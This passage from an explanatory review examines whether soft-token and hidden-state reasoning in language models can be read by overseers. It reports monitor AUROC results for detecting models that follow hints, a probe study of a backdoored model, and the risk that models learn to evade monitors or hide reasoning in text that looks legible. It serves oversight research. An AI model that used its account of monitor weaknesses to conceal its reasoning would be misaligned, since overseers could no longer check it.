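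This is informative because training only requires the averaged vector to help the model continue, not the list to name the words in its segment. If the model had developed its own code, the lists could have been full of unrelated words. But one of the values of $K$ is 300, and nobody can follow an argument by reading 300 words at every step. Some matches are also likely to be chance, since digits and arithmetic signs are common in all these problems. Scoring the lists against the solution to a different problem would show how many.

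The test also requires the written solution, which a reader wouldn't have. Without it, the reader would have to select the right words from the list and put them in order, which is harder than checking the list for "20", "×" and "0.5".

Deng and colleagues also estimated how many alternative solutions each run supports. They wrote out several ways of solving each problem and checked how much probability the soft tokens gave to the words in each. On average, the evidence was spread over three or four solutions, and the second most likely solution had more than 60% of the probability of the first. They conclude that the model reasons along several paths at once.

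That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Different solutions to one problem share many numbers and steps. In the worked example, the original solution and one of the alternatives both multiply 20 by 0.5, so the same words count as evidence for both. Even if a list contains two separate solutions, the model might use only one. A better test would be to remove the words that belong to only one solution and check whether the answer changes.

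### Coconut with and without its hidden steps

Researchers have examined Coconut more closely than any other trained method, although its inputs contain no list of words. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested it on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that use invented words in statements such as "every wug is a blicket". The model has to follow a chain of these statements to decide which of two categories an individual belongs to. The task was designed to reward exploring several chains at once.

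They trained four pretrained models with Coconut, then removed the hidden steps so that each model had to choose between the two answers immediately after the question.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut without hidden steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
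| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The hidden steps contributed at most one percentage point. The training helped, since every model beat its counterpart with written reasoning, but it did so by improving the model's ability to find the answer in a single pass.

The logit lens showed the same thing in GPT-2. The final answer was the top candidate at the first hidden step and stayed there. In a model trained on written reasoning, the top candidate in the early steps was the next link in the chain, and the answer ranked first only at the end. Someone reading Coconut's readout could therefore predict the answer from the beginning without learning anything about how the model found it, so predicting the answer is not a sufficient test of whether someone can follow the reasoning.

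Small models that had never learned from ordinary text gave very different results. A two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task scored 94.5% with its hidden steps and 13.8% without them. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated this with three random seeds, the averages were 96.0% and 30.9%, so the size of the drop varies, but the model's performance clearly depends on the steps. Its readout also contained real alternatives, with the most weight on the correct next link and a substantial share on other links available from the same point.

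This is the best evidence that a trained model can keep several candidates open in a form that a vocabulary readout reveals. But the conditions were favourable, because the model had a vocabulary of only 40 tokens, each with one fixed role in the puzzles. The researchers also compared the candidates only with one another, so their plots couldn't show any weight on other tokens.

The two groups of models differed in their training signals as well as in pretraining, so either could explain the difference. The models trained from scratch learned to name the first link after one hidden step, the second after two, and so on. The pretrained models only had to produce the remaining written steps and the answer. The score of 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that without hidden steps the model was naming something else, perhaps an earlier link.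 Training a pretrained model to name each link in turn would show whether the signal or the pretraining matters more.

The shape of the network also matters. The two-layer model and a twelve-layer model each had about 15 million parameters, but the two-layer model had embeddings of 768 numbers and the twelve-layer model had embeddings of 320. The twelve-layer model scored 72.4% with its hidden steps and 70.0% without them, so it hardly used them. Wider embeddings may make it easier to keep several candidates apart in one vector.

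Coconut's readout looks much worse on less artificial problems. Fahes and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with Coconut and found that the top-1 words from the model's hidden steps were repetitive and impossible to interpret. But the model solved only 13.6% of GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than a version trained to answer without reasoning, so its hidden steps may have contained little reasoning to read.

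Equivalent tests for soft tokens are still missing. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest the models trained in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* for future work. Their replacement test would need almost no adaptation, and running it on a model before and after this training would show whether the less probable words had gained influence.

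## Could an overseer rely on soft tokens?

An overseer can catch a particular kind of misbehaviour without following every step of a model's reasoning if something in the run, such as the text, the word lists or the internal activity, reliably differs when the model misbehaves. Nobody seems to have tested this on soft tokens. The closest experiment, by Ferreira and colleagues, compared models that feed back hidden states with models that reason in writing or not at all.

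### Catching a model that follows a hint

All the models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One answered directly, another wrote out its reasoning, and two, trained with methods called CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in six hidden-state steps. CODI trains the same network to solve problems both in writing and with hidden states. When the network uses hidden states, training moves its internal state just before the answer closer to the one it has at that point in the written solution. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a separate model that learns to turn each hidden state into the written step it replaces.

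The hint was a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Wrong hints would have made detection too easy. A model rarely gives a particular wrong answer without a hint, so the answer alone would usually show that it had followed the hint.

At first, some models didn't follow hints. A correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5% to 30.7%, for example. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on examples with hints until its accuracy with a correct hint was above 90%, which hardly changed its accuracy without one. They saved several versions of each model during fine-tuning, so the results cover models that relied on hints to different degrees.

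The monitors received only the run with the hint. Text monitors were language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. They read the question, the hint and the answer, plus any written reasoning or readout of the hidden states. The logit-lens readout listed the top ten tokens for each hidden state. Activation probes were small classifiers, also trained on labelled examples, that took as input the model's hidden states while the model wrote the answer.

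The table gives each monitor's average AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random run that relied on the hint than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The monitors were trained on arithmetic problems like those in GSM8K or on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options. They were then tested on unfamiliar questions from SVAMP (arithmetic) and SIQA (social situations). The GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the reported changes between datasets, so they may be off by 0.01.

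| Reasoning | Monitor uses | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
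| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Answer and decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

### Why readouts helped in arithmetic

In arithmetic, a model that follows a hint often contradicts its own working. In one example, the written steps end at 80, but the model answers 60. The answer differed from the last computed step in 79% of runs that relied on the hint and in 4% of the others.

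Common-sense questions make it easier to give a plausible excuse for an answer. On ECQA, the reasoning didn't mention the chosen option in 26% of hint-reliant runs and 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in hint-reliant runs with reasoning from random other questions, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. So the weakness on ECQA isn't specific to hidden states, since ordinary written reasoning didn't help there either.

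The readouts of the hidden states were also worse on ECQA than on GSM8K, where they often contained numbers from the calculation. On ECQA, CODI's most frequent logit-lens words were "typically", "especially" and "generally". SIM-CoT's decoder kept producing sentences about people going on holiday in a house, even for a question about where the United States keeps its gold.

Text that is easier to read can be less useful to a monitor. On GSM8K, the monitor did better with the logit lens's loose words and symbols (0.89) than with the decoder's complete equations (0.83), which were often repetitive or hard to connect with the problem. The top-1 text from a soft run could also be fluent without being more useful.

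The readouts also helped much less on unfamiliar arithmetic. Adding the logit lens to the answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on GSM8K, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 on SVAMP. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitoring transfers well in arithmetic, which is true of the overall scores but not of most of the readout's benefit. For SIM-CoT, the four most common logit-lens words on SVAMP were "answer" and its variants, which are unlikely to reveal much about a calculation.

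A monitor can also score well without detecting any use of the hint. Once a model nearly always gives the hinted answer, the runs that count as hint-reliant are those on questions it would otherwise get wrong. A monitor could learn which questions are hard for the model and ignore the reasoning. This may be why monitors did so well on GSM8K when the model wrote no reasoning and they had only the question, hint and answer.

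### Why activation probes held up

On GSM8K, the probes scored 0.90 or 0.91 for every kind of reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues suggest this is because the model's internal state still reflects its reliance on the hint when it writes the answer, however it represented the earlier steps. The probes relied mostly on activations at the answer. They could also be detecting how hard the question was for the model, or how unsure the model was.

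The probes were less consistent on the other questions. For SIM-CoT, the probe did no better than the text monitors on ECQA, and on SIQA it fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Flagging every run whose answer matched the hint scored 0.63.

When Ferreira and colleagues limited both types of monitor to the reasoning steps on GSM8K, text monitors mostly beat probes on written reasoning, but probes beat monitors that read logit-lens text on hidden states. So the logit-lens text seems to leave out some of the evidence in the hidden states. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), by Sharan Ramjee, applies probes to a Coconut-style model trained to have a hidden bad behaviour (a backdoor). Ferreira and colleagues report that its probes detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked aligned.

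Training a probe requires examples of the behaviour it should detect. An overseer could train one for hint-following or a known backdoor, but not for behaviour nobody has anticipated. This is a reason to want reasoning that people can read, even when probes score better.

### What carries over to soft tokens

The experiment provides little direct evidence about soft tokens because it used hidden-state reasoning in small models, which the researchers had to train to follow hints. They also warn that training a model against a monitor might teach it to evade detection, but they didn't test this.

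A soft run may be easier to monitor because its word list records the actual input, whereas the logit lens only estimates what a hidden state favours. A run of Soft Thinking also has thousands of steps instead of six, and in models without extra training its top-1 text reads much like written reasoning. If the model copied a hinted answer, the text would probably still contain a calculation that led to a different answer. On common-sense questions, there is no reason to expect soft tokens to do better than written reasoning.

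In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) tested whether the soft tokens from Soft Thinking can replace written reasoning, but not whether they can expose misbehaviour. They replaced the written reasoning before the end of a response with up to 128 soft tokens and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the remaining text. Across five models, the soft tokens restored little of what the written reasoning had contributed. Soft tokens from a different question worked about as well, so even this small effect wasn't specific to the problem. The hidden states of CODI and SIM-CoT restored most of what the written reasoning had contributed, but they were tested on easier problems.

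Soft Thinking normally runs for much longer than 128 steps, so 128 steps may be too few to contain a full solution. Seddik and Fard also sampled eight answers to each question and checked whether the soft tokens could distinguish questions whose answers conflicted from those whose answers agreed. The soft tokens did no better than the embedding of the question itself. This result matters more for oversight because it is evidence against using soft tokens to judge how sure a model is of its answer. However, the test was simple and used the averaged vectors, so a monitor with the full lists might do better.

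### Hopes and doubts

People debating oversight usually contrast ordinary text with raw hidden states. Few, if any, seem to argue directly that soft tokens are a safe compromise between the two, but several positions are relevant.

An overseer might hope to read soft tokens because they are built from the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues write that a concept token "encapsulates multiple meanings from related discrete tokens", so a reader should be able to look up what it contains. A forum post, *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese*, makes a related case for a middle way between single tokens and neuralese, a nickname for reasoning in vectors that don't correspond to natural language. It argues that a single token is too narrow a channel, while a raw vector loses the connection to language. It suggests passing each vector through more text, such as several tokens or a longer string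 of characters.

Soft tokens also send more than one word through the vocabulary. But unlike an average of tokens, several tokens in a row can form a phrase that people already know how to read, so the post's argument is stronger for short phrases than for mixtures.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest building monitoring into the design. A model could combine written and hidden reasoning, or reserve some hidden steps for information that training makes easy to monitor. A similar design for soft tokens could use ordinary tokens for conclusions and mixtures elsewhere, which would at least let an overseer check the conclusions.

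Seddik and Fard deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition of a good latent thought. They call it "a property of an observer" and warn that the best representation for a model may be opaque to people. If they are right, pressure to improve performance won't by itself keep the word lists readable. There is also pressure to reduce computation. *worries about latent reasoning in llms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Coconut needs an average of 8.2 passes through the network on GSM8K, compared with 25.0 for written reasoning, though its accuracy results are mixed. A developer who dropped the vocabulary to save computation, as in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, would no longer get a word list as a by-product.

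*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy proposed on the forum LessWrong, uses "neuralese" only for reasoning of unlimited depth in a recurrent latent space, and "encoded reasoning" for cases such as extra information hidden in text that looks legible. Soft tokens could fit either category. With encoded reasoning, an overseer might trust a list of ordinary words that the model had come to use in other ways. Three checks could help to find out whether this happens.

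### Replacing each mixture with its top-1 token

Researchers could take a finished soft run, replace every mixture with its top-1 token, and have the model write its answer from the resulting text. The recorded steps have to stay fixed because, if the model generated new steps after each replacement, plain Soft Thinking would become greedy decoding, and one early difference could change everything that followed. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that replacing a single mixture barely changed the hidden states, but this test would measure how replacing all the mixtures in a run affects the answer.

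If the answers stay the same, the top-1 text is enough for the model to reach them, though it may leave out why the reasoning went that way. The test would be too easy if the text already stated the answer, so researchers should cut each run off before that point. They should also try removing the reasoning entirely, since Coconut's puzzle results show that a model may not need it.

The number of problems tested also matters. If none of 300 answers changes, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A test of that size would be enough to describe typical runs, but not to rule out rare failures in a system that handles millions of requests.

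If the answers change, the other words in the mixtures probably mattered, though the lists could still be readable. For example, the model may have used a 40% weight on "multiply" as a reader would expect. The answers could also change because top-1 tokens from successive mixtures don't always fit together, which makes the text awkward.

### Swapping in a mixture that reads the same

Researchers could test whether the words mean what they seem to mean by replacing 60% "add" and 40% "multiply" with 60% "sum" and 40% "times", then checking whether the model continues in the same way. Seddik and Fard describe a related property, lexical invariance, which means that outputs with the same meaning should have the same representation. They acknowledge that it "has no measure yet", so researchers would have to develop this check.

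The synonym swap should be compared with a swap to unrelated words that moves the input vector equally far. Synonyms often have similar embeddings, so unrelated words might otherwise have a larger effect only because they change the input more. Seddik and Fard's controls, a random vector and a representation from another question, would also be useful.

| Swap that reads the same | Unrelated swap | Likely explanation |
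|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Large effect | The model uses the words roughly as a reader would |
| Little effect | Little effect | The model makes little use of the mixture at this step |
| Large effect | Large effect | The apparent meaning misses something the model uses |

Even the result in the last row wouldn't prove that the model had developed a code. "Times" can also mean "occasions", and changing a word in ordinary text can also change what comes next. People who don't know the results should choose the replacements, and making the same swaps in written reasoning would show how much change is normal.

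A good result wouldn't rule out a code in the weights, because the swap keeps them at 60% and 40%. Changing the weights slightly, for example to 57% and 43%, would test that separately. If this often affected the trained model's answer but not the original model's, training would probably have given the exact weights a use that the words don't show.

### Asking a reader to predict the next step

The most direct check is to compare readers' predictions with and without the lists. The group without lists is essential because a skilled reader may solve the problem unaided. Readers should predict the next step as well as the answer, because Coconut's readout showed the answer from the start.

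The reader could be a person or another model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses a language model to judge readouts from filler tokens. The judge gets 50 top tokens from another model's internal state and has to identify the numbers, person, place or concept that model was working with. Some prompts tell the judge that the target is a city or a chemical element. This hint makes the task easier than real oversight, where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

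A model reader should also be compared with people. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of readouts from image tokens, used GPT-5 as a judge and checked it against human annotations of 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. But the judge accepted a readout if at least one of its five descriptions fitted the image. A similar rule for soft tokens would pass a list with one relevant word and four misleading ones.

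Models may also be able to use text that people can't. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tests this by giving people and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same questions about text written for models in a way that makes it harder for people to read. If a model could predict the next step from soft-token lists and people couldn't, the lists would still be useful for automated monitoring, but people would have to trust the monitor's interpretation.

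Failure would be harder to interpret, because the lists might lack the information or the reader might need more practice with them. Single tokens can also be the wrong unit. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that many concepts, such as "black hole", span several tokens. Success would show that the lists help with the kinds of problems tested, but not that they reveal reasoning a model has been trained to conceal.

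Ferreira and colleagues' hint test could provide a more safety-relevant target for prediction. Researchers could give hints to a soft-token model and compare a monitor that reads the top-1 text with one that also gets the lists. The length of the lists would be a practical problem. CODI's six hidden steps produce 60 logit-lens words, but a typical QwQ-32B run of 10,627 steps could produce up to 159,000 list entries. Most steps have one dominant word, so the monitor could skip those and read the lists only where several words have similar weights. However, this filter would miss any information that training had moved into the small weights at the skipped steps.
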